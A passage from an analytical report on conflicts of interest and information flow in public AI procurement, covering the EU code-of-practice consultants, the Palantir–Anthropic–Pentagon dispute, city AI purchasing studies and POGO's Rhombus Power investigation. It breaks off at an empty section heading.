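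The Commission could check for bias by comparing a random sample of the original comments with the summaries. If the consultants favoured their business partners, comments that Microsoft opposed should be missing or weakened in the summaries more often than equally common comments on other subjects. This would be much easier than proving bias in a classified acceptance report, because the original comments exist and many are from organizations that would be happy to publish them.

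Carvalho also asked for a description of the consultants' tasks. His correspondence with the Commission refers to about eight relevant documents, including the contract, progress reports and a final report. The Commission asked him to limit his request to 15 documents, then sent three more replies with attachments in 2026, so he may already have some of this evidence.

### How developers lobbied in the open

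The third draft, which the AI Office released in March 2025, was weaker than the second in several places. The second had listed "large-scale, illegal discrimination" among the systemic risks that developers of the most advanced models must assess. Microsoft and Google argued in identical wording that assessing this risk should be optional, and the third draft made it optional. Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that seven members of the European Parliament who had worked on the AI Act objected to the "suddenly entirely voluntary" treatment of some risks to fundamental rights and democracy.

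The copyright rules changed in a similar way. The experts had proposed that developers carry out "copyright due diligence" on data they get from others. In the third draft, developers only had to make "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" about it. A ban on copyright-infringing uses of a model became a duty to make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of infringing output.

Developers had leverage because the code was voluntary. Meta's top lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google also cast doubt on its participation. One civil society representative told the campaign groups that the code would be "a joke, a massive waste of resources" without the developers' signatures. The US government sent the Commission a letter criticizing the code.

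The changes closely match what Microsoft and Google requested, which is good evidence that lobbying worked, though the experts may have found some of the arguments convincing. The companies could make these arguments without the consultants' help. Microsoft and Google sent their papers to EU governments, whose representatives had to approve the code, and developers met the experts directly in the workshops. The published evidence does not connect any change in the text to a consultant. The investigation came out before the final version, so it covers only the first three drafts.

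The Commission denied that developers had an unfair advantage. Kroet reports in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said nobody had received "structural favouring" and everyone had the same opportunity to take part "through the same channels". The second claim is hard to reconcile with the separate workshops. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain offered a better defence. He suggested that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise in which the Commission included civil society, which the AI Act did not require, and developers got direct access in return.

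As reported, Regnier's answer addressed developers' access but not the consultants. Wavestone cited its customers' privacy in declining to tell Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl which tasks the three organizations had carried out, and it did not answer their questions about conflicts of interest. Intellera and CEPS did not respond.

### The complaint to the Ombudsman

In June 2025 the two groups complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. They told Table.Media that the Commission had still not answered their follow-up questions by then (*GPAI Code of Conduct*, 2025). Kroet reports in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the complaint focused on the commercial interests of Wavestone and Intellera. In it, the groups quoted the tender's requirement that firms have no conflicting interests "which may negatively affect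 the contract performance", and argued that the Commission should reject any consultancy with a vested commercial interest.

Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management at the University of Vaasa in Finland, was more cautious. He told the campaign groups that the Commission has wide discretion in hiring consultants, and that having ties "does not necessarily and automatically mean they have a conflict of interest". But he thought these ties could compromise the consultants and might be a political problem even if they were legal. He thought it was important to know whether the three organizations had declared their ties, and whether the Commission had accepted them or checked for conflicts itself.

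No outcome of the complaint is public. The European Ombudsman's *Search inquiries* page lists 20 conflict-of-interest and other ethics cases from July 2025 to October 2026, and none concerns the code's consultants. The complaint is also missing from the cases on integrity and contracts in the Ombudsman's *Annual Report 2025*. The office handled 3,490 new complaints that year and opened 492 inquiries, so it may never have investigated this one.

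The Ombudsman did investigate a separate complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory about the private bodies that write technical standards for the AI Act. That inquiry did not concern the consultants. It led to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) in November 2026.

Even an Ombudsman decision on the consultants might not reveal whether their work was biased. In procurement cases, the Ombudsman examines whether officials followed the rules and treated people fairly. The European Ombudsman's *Grants and procurement cases report 2022-2024* states that the office's role is "not to re-evaluate a project proposal or tender".

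### The EU's test for conflicts of interest

The Financial Regulation, the law on how EU institutions spend their budget, requires the Commission to check bidders for conflicts of interest before it awards a contract. The test, as the campaign groups quote it, is whether a conflicting interest "can affect or risk the capacity to perform the contract" independently, impartially and objectively. The complainant does not have to prove that the work was biased. But the European Ombudsman's *Decision on how the European Commission handled concerns* says, citing a 2007 court judgment, that the Commission can exclude a firm only if the conflict is "real and not hypothetical". Three earlier cases show how much disagreement this standard allows.

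In 2020 the Commission hired BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, to study how banking rules should account for environmental and social goals. BlackRock invests in companies that such rules could affect. Emily O'Reilly, then the Ombudsman, found that the Commission should have been "more vigilant", according to Agence Europe's *Commission should have been “more vigilant” in the ‘BlackRock’ case*. She thought officials should have asked why BlackRock's bid was unusually low. A firm might bid low to gain influence over rules that matter to its clients. She also called it "questionable" for the Commission to conclude that it had no legal reason to exclude BlackRock.

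O'Reilly still did not find maladministration, her office's term for a failure to act properly. She considered the legal definition of a conflict of interest too vague for a case like this and asked the Commission to improve its guidelines. Her ruling could not force the Commission to cancel the contract (Marsh and Gillespie, 2020, *EU watchdog warns of risks after BlackRock appointed as ESG advisor*).

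In 2023 the Commission cancelled a contract with a consultancy it had hired to study whether its past predictions about competition after company mergers had been correct. The consultancy had also helped large companies apply for permission to merge, so its other clients had an interest in the kind of decisions it was judging. The Commission at first defended the award, saying it had taken steps to reduce the risk. After the Ombudsman opened an inquiry, it ended the contract because people might see the study as biased, according to the European Ombudsman's *Decision on how the European Commission dealt with concerns* (2023). The Ombudsman then closed the case without inspecting the file on the award, so she never ruled on whether there had been a real conflict. The Commission can evidently choose to act on the appearance of bias, even though the appearance alone may not be enough to exclude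 a bidder.

The Commission prevailed in the tobacco case. In January 2023 an EU agency awarded a framework contract on tobacco policy to a consortium that included the European Network for Smoking Prevention, a non-profit group. Tobacco manufacturers complained that the network was biased against them. The Commission replied that the network would put the lead contractor in touch with experts and would make no policy decisions. Officials had also examined the consortium's declarations and its staff's CVs.

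In February 2025 O'Reilly accepted this assessment, although she criticized the Commission for not explaining it to the manufacturers. She reasoned in part that the network would not undermine the policy because it and the Commission both wanted to reduce smoking. But a contractor who shares the client's goal may still be reluctant to report evidence that the policy is failing, as the CIA's experience with its interrogation programme suggests.

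The Commission could use part of the tobacco decision to defend its choice of consultants for the AI code. The consultants too had a supporting role, although summarizing comments involves more judgement than finding experts. But their partners and members included companies that the code was meant to restrain. In that respect they were closer to BlackRock, and the Commission could not easily argue that their interests matched its own.

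The Commission has tightened its procedures since the BlackRock case. In August 2022 it gave staff a clearer definition of professional conflicts of interest and told them to assess any safeguards a bidder offers. EU procurement law now also excludes bidders with such conflicts, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ethics standards in the EU administration*. When the Commission ordered the work on the AI code, it asked bidders to state "whether you have a conflict of interest". That question left bidders to judge their own ties, and a consultancy that saw nothing wrong with a Microsoft partnership could honestly have answered no. SAIC's scientist had made the same kind of judgement about his work for the nuclear regulator.

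The Commission also had to check for conflicts again in 2024, when it ordered this job. The framework contract predated both Wavestone's Copilot announcement and Accenture's purchase of Intellera, so officials who relied on declarations from 2022 would have missed both. In the tobacco case, O'Reilly said she trusted the Commission to check for conflicts before each new job under a framework contract. The contract file for the AI code should show whether the Commission did so for this job.

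## Palantir, Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a risk to its supply chain, and by October the Pentagon had stopped using Claude. Defence officials trace the break partly to a conversation between Anthropic and Palantir, which a Palantir executive reported to the Pentagon. In this case, Palantir gave the government information that Anthropic says was wrong, whereas in most of the earlier cases the worry was that an intermediary had withheld awkward information.

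### Two routes into the Pentagon

Officials used Claude on classified networks through Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform and Amazon's Top Secret Cloud, according to *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* (Albergotti, 2026). Anthropic supplied the model and other companies ran it. Anthropic also had its own Pentagon agreement, worth up to $200 million, so it was a direct contractor for some of the department's work and a supplier to contractors for the rest.

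In February 2026, Claude was the only AI model available on the military's classified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment*, though Albergotti calls it one of a few. Claude was usually a small part of the software Palantir built. After talking to people at the company, Albergotti estimated that language models made up about 10% to 20% of a typical custom application. The models made the program easier to use or searched data for patterns.

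### The conversation after the Venezuela raid

In January 2026 US forces seized Nicolás Maduro, then Venezuela's president. Claude appeared on the screens of officials monitoring the raid, although Albergotti thinks it played no meaningful part in the capture.

Albergotti heard that an Anthropic official discussed the raid with a senior Palantir executive soon afterwards, at one of the companies' regular check-ins. The executive came away thinking that Anthropic disapproved and, according to a senior defence official, reported the conversation to the Pentagon. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* gives a slightly different account from a senior administration official, who said that an Anthropic executive contacted Palantir to ask whether Claude had been used, in a way that implied disapproval.

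Anthropic called the account false. It said it had discussed the matter with industry partners only in "routine discussions on strictly technical matters", if at all.

According to court papers, Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating with Anthropic, wrote a memo on March 2 setting out the case against the company. He complained that its leaders had "questioned the use of their technology in our warfighting systems" even though their contract with "our Prime contractor" clearly permitted that use. He later said he meant a comment by an Anthropic executive to a software vendor. He didn't name the executive or the vendor, but the description fits the press reports about Palantir.

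The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government's record did not show whether the executive had been questioning Claude's ability to do the job, the legality or morality of the operation, or something else. The difference matters for safety because a careful buyer would want a developer to ask whether its model coped with a task, whereas a developer that objects to the task may be about to withdraw its product. A Palantir executive worried about such an objection could easily mistake a question about performance for one.

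Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Pentagon before it acted that the company had no objection to the use of Claude in the operation. Neither side disputes this. In his memo, Michael still cited the comment by someone at Anthropic as one of his reasons for distrusting the company. He was relying on a Palantir executive's impression of what that person meant, and no published record shows that anyone checked it with the speaker.

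### The demand for "all lawful uses"

The argument about contract terms had started months before the raid. In September 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot platform. The department told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow the Pentagon, its contractors and its subcontractors "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. On January 9 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

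Anthropic gave somewhat different reasons for the two bans. It said Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could kill soldiers or civilians. This was a safety assessment by the firm that had trained and tested the model. Its case against surveillance was also partly technical: it warned that Claude might collect more about Americans than the user intended. But its main argument was that existing law was not written for what AI can do with large amounts of personal data. A government can reasonably reply that this is for Congress to decide.

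Amodei gave these warnings to Michael directly, by email and in meetings. He wrote on January 15 that Anthropic's proposals came from its knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". So the most important safety information in the dispute does not seem to have passed through Palantir. The Pentagon had it because it was negotiating its own contract with the developer. An agency that dealt only with an integrator might never have received it.

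Military officials told Albergotti that suppliers should have no role in deciding how the Pentagon uses technology during operations. They also thought it unworkable to negotiate each of the many tasks that fall in a grey area between permitted and banned uses. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception. Planners worried that they might rely on Palantir's software and discover mid-operation that a supplier's rules forbade that use.

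That last worry is serious when a model is part of another company's product. A commander who uses Palantir's software has no particular reason to know that a third company has restricted part of it. But the Pentagon could also deal with this by telling commanders about the restrictions or choosing another model, and Amodei had offered to help it switch. Anthropic could not have turned Claude off during an operation, although the model might still have refused a request.

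Palantir's position was closer to the Pentagon's. Albergotti reports that the company, as a matter of principle, does not try to control how the US government uses its technology.

At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said many other vendors had never raised such concerns. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. Anthropic refused publicly on February 26.

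### The designation and the lawsuits

On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred all companies that do business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Agencies began looking for Claude in other companies' work as well as in their own. State Department staff were told to cancel everything with Anthropic and "strip them out as a sub", meaning a subcontractor.

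The formal designation followed on March 3 under two laws. One, passed in 2010, lets the Pentagon exclude suppliers from its national security systems to prevent sabotage. The other is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Challenges under that act go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic filed two cases on March 9, and they have had opposite results.

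On March 26, the California court suspended the two public orders and the designation made under the 2010 law. The injunction neither required the Pentagon to use Claude nor stopped it from moving to other models. On August 27, the court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It held that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had no articulable reason to expect sabotage.

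On April 8, the appeals court refused to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the court weighed a limited financial risk to one company against "judicial management of how, and through whom" the military gets AI during a conflict. On September 25, the court upheld that designation two to one. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that using Claude in its systems, "by the Department or its contractors", was a national security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

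On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), it argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The case was still open in late November, with no settlement announced. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse writes that the court will probably agree to rehear it, and points to three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings for the executive. The government had also appealed the March injunction, but both sides asked to pause that appeal until the Washington court ruled.

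The litigation also tested how far the Pentagon can control a subcontractor. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) argued that the Pentagon could have removed the company as a subcontractor by negotiating a change to the prime contract. The Pentagon replied in the California case that its ordinary purchasing powers did not adequately address the risk Anthropic posed as a subcontractor. The California court noted that Michael's memo had not mentioned this problem, and that rules already restrict subcontracts with excluded firms.

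Government lawyers said the designation applied only where Anthropic was a formal subcontractor for a specific Pentagon project, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. A contractor could still use Claude under a general licence to write software for a national security system. The same model could therefore be banned from one contractor's work and allowed in another's, depending on how each had contracted with Anthropic.

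### Whose usage policy bound the Pentagon

By January 2026 the government version of Anthropic's usage policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

Anthropic says that the Pentagon's use of Claude through other companies' platforms was subject to the policy and that, to its knowledge, the Pentagon did not object at first. But the platform companies, not the Pentagon, accepted the terms. The policy would have bound military users only if Palantir had put matching terms into its own contract with the Pentagon, and the text of that contract is not public. Michael's memo referred to Anthropic's terms with the prime contractor, so he at least knew they existed.

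Suppose an analyst had used Claude for something the policy banned. Anthropic could see neither the prompts nor their risk scores, so it would probably have learned of the breach only if Palantir or someone in the Pentagon told it. Palantir would have had to report its most important customer to a supplier, to enforce a kind of rule it does not believe in. If Palantir had done so, Anthropic could have complained or refused to supply the next model, but the existing one would have kept running.

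The usage policy therefore depended on the Pentagon's willingness to follow it. This makes the Pentagon's fear of an "operational veto" look exaggerated, but it also means the policy gave the public little protection against the uses Anthropic thought unsafe. If the Pentagon's account of the January conversation is right, Anthropic had to ask Palantir whether Claude had been used in the raid.

Usage policies had more effect when a contractor asked for permission. Albergotti reports that in September 2025 Anthropic turned down requests from contractors working with federal law enforcement agencies because some of the tasks, including surveillance of US citizens, would have broken its rules. But a contractor has an obvious reason not to ask if it expects a refusal and knows that the developer cannot see its prompts.

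### Palantir's interests

In the worked example, the integrator softens a report to protect its income from the developer. Palantir had more reason to protect its income from the government. Defence contracts brought it hundreds of millions of dollars a year, while Anthropic supplied one component of its software. If the Pentagon had later found out that Palantir knew about a supplier's objections and kept quiet, Palantir could have suffered far more damage than Anthropic could inflict.

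This gave Palantir a good reason to report the conversation, and gave the executive a reason to do so even if the evidence was thin. Palantir would risk little by passing on a harmless question, but staying silent about a real threat to operations could do it great harm. Officials who receive such reports should expect some false alarms.

The same interest would not make Palantir as quick to report wrong answers from Claude, because a fault in Claude would also be a fault in an application that Palantir had sold. The public record contains one report from Palantir to the Pentagon about Anthropic's attitude and none about Claude's performance, though Palantir may well have sent performance reports that remain classified. Even so, the Pentagon should not assume that Palantir would be as candid about its own product as it was about a supplier.

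It is also uncertain whether Palantir gained from the break. It had to replace a model its customers liked, but it no longer had to accept restrictions it disagreed with. Nothing published connects the January report to the Pentagon's plan in August to buy more from Palantir without competition.

### Replacing Claude

A Pentagon official predicted in February that Claude would be "an enormous pain in the ass to disentangle". Another official told Axios that rival models were "just behind" for specialized government work. At the time, the military ran models from OpenAI, Google and xAI only on its unclassified systems.

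On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days, until about the start of September, to remove Anthropic's products. The removal took somewhat longer. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that, as of September 11, officials expected to move all classified work off Claude by October. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean news report citing the BBC, attributes the delay to Claude's presence in several systems, including Palantir's Maven Smart System, where it sorted and analysed intelligence.

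Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said in October that Claude had "already been replaced", with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). His claim is believable if language models are only a tenth or a fifth of a Palantir application. Engineers could then change the model and adjust its instructions while leaving the rest of the application, including its links to military data, in place.

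But Sankar was describing his own company's work to a public that included its customers and investors. "No operational impact" could mean that the new models do the job as well as Claude did, or only that nothing stopped working. A model that misses slightly more in intelligence reports would not cause an outage. To find out whether the new models do as well, someone would have to run them and Claude on the same tasks and compare their errors, and the Pentagon has published no such comparison.

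Some other contractors could replace Anthropic's models more easily than others. One Anthropic partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Trade associations told the California court that some of their members would have to "reengineer their government offerings" to keep their Pentagon contracts, and that others had no clear guidance on products that already contained work done with Anthropic's help.

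The Pentagon came out of the dispute less dependent on Anthropic but at least as dependent on Palantir. During the seven months, Anthropic could not use the Pentagon's dependence on Claude to keep its restrictions, because the Pentagon could keep running the models it already had while it looked for others. Palantir would probably be much harder to remove, since its software holds the connections to the data and it can offer a different model when a developer falls out with the government.

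### Who tested the model

The court papers in the dispute describe unusually clearly who tests a model before it reaches the military, and some of those testers probably had ties to Anthropic. The Pentagon did not, however, accuse Palantir, Amazon or Anthropic of falsifying a safety assessment or hiding test results, and Anthropic said that government customers had only ever praised Claude's performance.

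Before the Pentagon approves a new version of Claude, the department and outside cloud providers test it. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its behaviour with baselines and with people's answers. Anthropic responds to feedback but does not run or supervise the tests. The California court relied on this description, which came from Anthropic's head of public sector work, when it rejected the claim that Anthropic could slip a hidden fault into its models. The government did not dispute the description and cited the testing in its own argument.

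The order calls the evaluations independent but does not name the cloud providers. Amazon hosted Claude on the classified network, so it was probably one of them. Anthropic disclosed in its appeal that Amazon's cloud business and Google each own at least 10% of its stock. Elsewhere the order says that the Pentagon's prime contractors also test new models, and Palantir would have been testing a component of its own product. None of this shows that a test was too lenient, and the Pentagon's own testers may have caught anything that the companies missed. But the evaluations were not fully independent, and the order does not discuss the companies' ties to Anthropic.

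The record also contains one assessment of Anthropic by an outside vendor, a preliminary "due diligence" report dated February 26. Hegseth had threatened the designation by then, so the vendor may have known which finding its client wanted. The court found that the report provided no evidence of the risks on which the designation was supposedly based. The vendor may have declined to supply a convenient finding, or it may not have been asked about those risks.

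Michael's memo supplied the finding. In it, he warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. The rules assigned this risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating the contract. A consultant in his position would have had a clear conflict of interest. The government later dropped the claim that Anthropic could interfere with a running model and argued instead that a future version might contain hidden faults.

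The Palantir and Amazon engineers who ran Claude for the Pentagon must have known that Anthropic had no access to it. Perhaps this basic fact about who controlled the model never reached Michael, the official judging the risk. The California court thought the stated reasons for the decision were a pretext. If it was right, better information from contractors would not have changed the decision.

Either way, other firms saw how much a company could lose by disagreeing with the Pentagon. In the worked case, the developer punishes an integrator for candour, but a government customer can do the same. Thirty-eight employees of AI companies told the California court that the Pentagon's actions would chill "professional debate" about the technology's dangers. Anthropic's situation differs from that of a firm writing a private test report, because Anthropic had refused contract terms and argued its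 case publicly. Still, one of its two restrictions was a warning that the model was not reliable enough for a use the Pentagon wanted to keep open. Anthropic estimated that the full ban could cost it billions of dollars in 2026, even though most of its customers are private. An integrator that depends on defence contracts would have much less other income to fall back on if it gave the same warning about the next model.

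## Whether public buyers can check what they are told

A biased report does the most harm when the client cannot tell that it is biased. Researchers and auditors have asked officials how they buy AI and what they can check. Their studies contain little about intermediaries' ties to vendors, but they give some indication of whether anyone would notice if such a tie had biased a report.

### Purchases that skip review

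Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024 for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*. All seven cities used AI from outside companies, and five could not build their own.

For a large purchase, a city typically asks vendors for proposals, scores them and negotiates a contract, but cities get most AI in other ways. Employees can buy anything below a set price with a city payment card, and many AI tools cost little or nothing. Cities also accept donated software and join contracts that another government has negotiated. Price is a poor measure of the risk these limits are meant to control, because even a free transcription tool can send residents' information to its maker. An IT director in one city said his department often could not see what other departments bought below the limit. Another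 city centrally reviewed every agreement with a company, even for gifts.

AI also appears in software that cities already use. One city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the new AI notetaker. Several others struggled to turn off AI features in essential programs.

The Open Contracting Partnership's *The surprising shifts in how the public sector is buying AI* (2025) describes much the same pattern. The group, which campaigns for more open public purchasing, spoke to more than fifty practitioners and experts in the United States, Europe and elsewhere. It found agencies getting AI through free pilots, grants, academic partnerships and features added to existing tools. The article does not explain how the group chose these people, so it is weaker evidence than the interviews in the seven cities.

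The Open Contracting Partnership also found that central IT offices increasingly negotiate licences for a whole government, while each agency decides how to use them. So the people using a tool may never see the answers the vendor gave to the official who questioned it, and that official may never see the tool in use. The group cites a poll in which more than 60% of public servants had experimented with AI but only 35% had received any guidance.

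When an agency buys an AI system without a safety assessment, an intermediary's ties to vendors matter less because there is no assessment for them to distort. The agency doesn't know how well the system works, and it may not even know which systems it has. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the US Small Business Administration had not consistently published the required annual inventory of its AI uses.

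### What vendors leave out

Cities that do ask vendors questions often use the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open-ended questions about a system's purpose, training data, performance and oversight. The GovAI Coalition, a network of more than 600 public bodies, mostly state and local governments, wrote it for vendors to fill in. In *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues examined 39 completed forms and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public bodies.

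Two researchers scored each form on a three-point scale from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group. Vendors did best at explaining what their product was for, with 16 of the 39 getting the top score. On training data, 22 got the lowest score. One vendor wrote only that it had used "tens of thousands of images".

More than half the forms (21 of 39) gave no performance results, and 18 of those mentioned a measure such as accuracy without giving a number. Vendors that gave numbers rarely described the test behind them, and none had used a public dataset, so an official could not compare two products. On one form, the vendor claimed 90% accuracy "based on internal testing". On another, the vendor answered the performance question with the time its product saved on writing reports, which is useful to a buyer but does not show how often the reports contain errors.

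Vendors have reasons for these omissions besides having something to hide. The coalition publishes many of the forms in a searchable catalogue, so vendors treat them partly as advertisements. They also worry that competitors will use public records laws to obtain anything a vendor tells a government. One vendor said the company would not want to describe its methods because "that's our edge".

Some vendors did not know the answers. Many of them build their products on a model from a company such as OpenAI, which has not told them what data it used. They were in effect integrators, and however honest they were, they could not tell a city much about the model itself. An independent integrator with no partnership or resale rights would also lack this information, though a partner of the developer might know more.

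A blank answer could still be informative if buyers treated it as bad news, because vendors with good results would then have a reason to publish them. In one of the cities that Johnson and colleagues studied, for example, an IT director refused to buy a product after the vendor told her that basic information about its model's performance was "proprietary". City policy required an AI review and did not allow that answer. In other cities the reviewers had no power to stop a purchase, and many purchases went ahead after the vendor had failed to meet the city's standards.

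Vendors in the seven cities also refused to say whether they would train their models on city data, or how accurate their systems were for different groups of residents. Cities generally had to sign a contract before they could use a system, and employees in several cities regretted the terms once problems appeared. One city that was struggling to reach its vendor discovered that its contract allowed five support calls.

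Kuehnert and colleagues argue that the form works better as the start of a conversation. A city privacy specialist told them that one vendor had answered frankly, if imperfectly, because it trusted the city not to use the answers against it. That is plausible, but Tirole's argument about long relationships also applies here. An official who has spent two years building trust with a vendor may get better information from it but be slower to act on that information.

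### Officials who cannot interpret the answers

Good answers from vendors help only if somebody in the agency understands them. A privacy manager in one of the seven cities said her department asked vendors for their R-squared value, which measures how much of the variation in an outcome a model accounts for, but she had no way of knowing whether the reported value was good. Another city bought an AI chatbot without considering that it might give residents false information, a risk that was "not part of the conversation" with the vendor.

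Federal agencies have more money and staff than cities, but they report similar trouble. GAO reviewed 13 AI acquisitions at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and at GSA, covering 44 contracts and agreements from September 2018 to February 2025. Some officials told GAO that they struggled to get technical experts, such as data scientists, to evaluate contractors' proposals. GAO picked the 13 acquisitions for variety, so the review cannot show how common the problem is across the government. In separate work, GAO reports that Veterans Affairs has difficulty hiring and developing an AI workforce.

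None of the four agencies systematically collected lessons from their AI purchases, because their policies did not require it. All four agreed to change this. If Homeland Security finds that a contractor's test report missed a serious problem but keeps no record that other agencies can read, Veterans Affairs may accept the contractor's next report without question.

An agency without experts can hire them. Some of the seven cities paid consultants, including some from the research firm Gartner, to advise them on AI and study the market. The interviews did not cover whether those consultants had ties to vendors. A city that cannot judge a vendor's answers would also find it hard to judge a consultant's advice about them, so it would have to rely on the consultant's reputation or on a second consultant.

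Other cities did their own testing. One wanted to know whether its gunshot detection system still worked. The vendor provided neither results nor advice on how to measure them, so staff devised their own measures. A chief information officer elsewhere valued such tests partly because they protect against vendors who report only their good results. But many of the employees thought testing was the vendor's job, which would leave the vendor judging its own product.

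These interviews probably make local government look more capable than it is. Johnson and colleagues found the cities through professional contacts, and most were large, while employees of the smaller cities felt least prepared. The consulting firm PwC helped fund the research through a centre at Carnegie Mellon University. Johnson and colleagues recommend that governments do more of this work themselves, which does not obviously serve PwC's interests.

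### Correcting a system from the outside

A buyer that cannot inspect a model can still examine and adjust its outputs. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tests how well this works for "early warning systems", which colleges use to predict who will drop out. Advisers then contact the students the system flags. Colleges usually get these systems from vendors that let them see each student's score but not change how the model calculates it.

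The researchers used 168,550 student records from a public college in Ontario, Canada. They imposed the limits a vendor's contract would normally set on a system built for research, so they could not look inside the model or retrain it. They then tried six published methods for making its results fairer to different groups of students.

No method can satisfy every definition of fairness when groups drop out at different rates. Suppose 40 of 100 students in one group will drop out, and 10 of 100 in another. A perfect system would flag exactly those students. A college could instead flag 25 in each group so that its dashboard showed equal treatment, but its advisers' lists would then miss 15 students who needed help in the first group and include 15 who didn't in the second.

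McConvey and colleagues found something similar in the real records. The methods moved errors from one group to another without consistently reducing the disparities, and they still served small, marginalized groups poorly. Two of the methods favoured groups that were already better off, because the researchers had set them up to treat a group's size as the sign of disadvantage. The researchers call the result "fairness theatre", meaning that the measures on the dashboard improve while students face the same errors or worse ones.

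The study shows that a public body can mislead itself about a system even when nobody is trying to deceive it. It is weaker evidence that the vendor's secrecy is to blame, because the study simulated the limits at a single college, and a college with full access to its model could also have used group size badly. But a college with full access could have looked for the cause of the disparities and perhaps changed the model, which it cannot do if it sees only scores.

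### Predictions for military commands

Rhombus Power, a company in Palo Alto, California, sells software to the US military and says the software can predict attacks. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, investigated the company using emails, military assessments and interviews with former employees and officials. POGO's *How DOD Insiders Opened Doors for a Firm Selling ‘Predictive’ AI*, published in October 2026, concludes that Rhombus often failed to deliver what it had advertised.

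Rhombus said its platform had predicted North Korean missile launches, Iranian attacks and clashes on the border between China and India, often weeks ahead. Its chief executive, Anshu Roy, said the platform had forecast Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine months in advance and "almost to the day". In a letter to Ukraine's defence minister, he said the forecast was accurate to within 12 hours. Rhombus won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million.

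A successful forecast is hard to evaluate without the unsuccessful ones. If a system issued 200 warnings in a year and attacks followed ten of them, the company could truthfully present ten successes, and a buyer who saw only those would not know that 95% of the warnings were false alarms. At one exhibition, according to The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Ready to Get Rich off Trump’s Defense Department*, visitors to the Rhombus booth watched slideshows of case studies on virtual reality headsets. A military command would learn more from a dated list of every warning, which it could compare with what happened and with what its own analysts had expected. The comparison with analysts matters especially for Ukraine, because US officials were publicly warning of an invasion weeks before it began.

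Rhombus had help from people military leaders knew. Michèle Flournoy, a senior Pentagon official under President Obama, advised the company and was managing partner of WestExec Advisors, a consultancy she founded with Antony Blinken. She wrote in 2023 that Rhombus was helping warn US authorities about movements of nuclear weapons that had often gone undetected before. WestExec helped Rhombus pitch directly to senior officers. When a deal with Special Operations Command was in trouble, Roy emailed Flournoy to ask for help getting "fully funded" and suggested she talk to the commander.

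Critics call this "shadow lobbying". POGO's reporter, Kyle Rempfer, said in Federal News Network's *Did a well-connected defense AI company mislead military commands* (2026) that officials find the idea of a strategic consultant or adviser "not as terrifying", presumably compared with a lobbyist. Flournoy may have believed everything she said about the product. But an adviser can easily depend on the company to know how well a classified system works, and her reputation would then make the company's claims more convincing even though they had been tested no further.

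Unlike the cities, the military had people who could judge the software, and some of their assessments were unfavourable. Staff at one or more commands believed Rhombus was using its relationships with senior leaders to cover up the product's failures. Military officials warned the company several times to stop going around official contracting channels. If the staff were right, commanders risked trusting a familiar former official over their own evaluators, much as Coast Guard managers went ahead despite their engineers' warnings.

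In the summer of 2026, Douglas Woodall, a former Rhombus vice president, sued the company, accusing it of failing to report foreign contacts and of mishandling classified information to "falsely inflate" the capabilities of products it sold overseas. Rhombus told POGO that an outside law firm had investigated and found no evidence to support his allegations. Rhombus's response does not establish whether the forecasts were accurate.

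### A review with invented references

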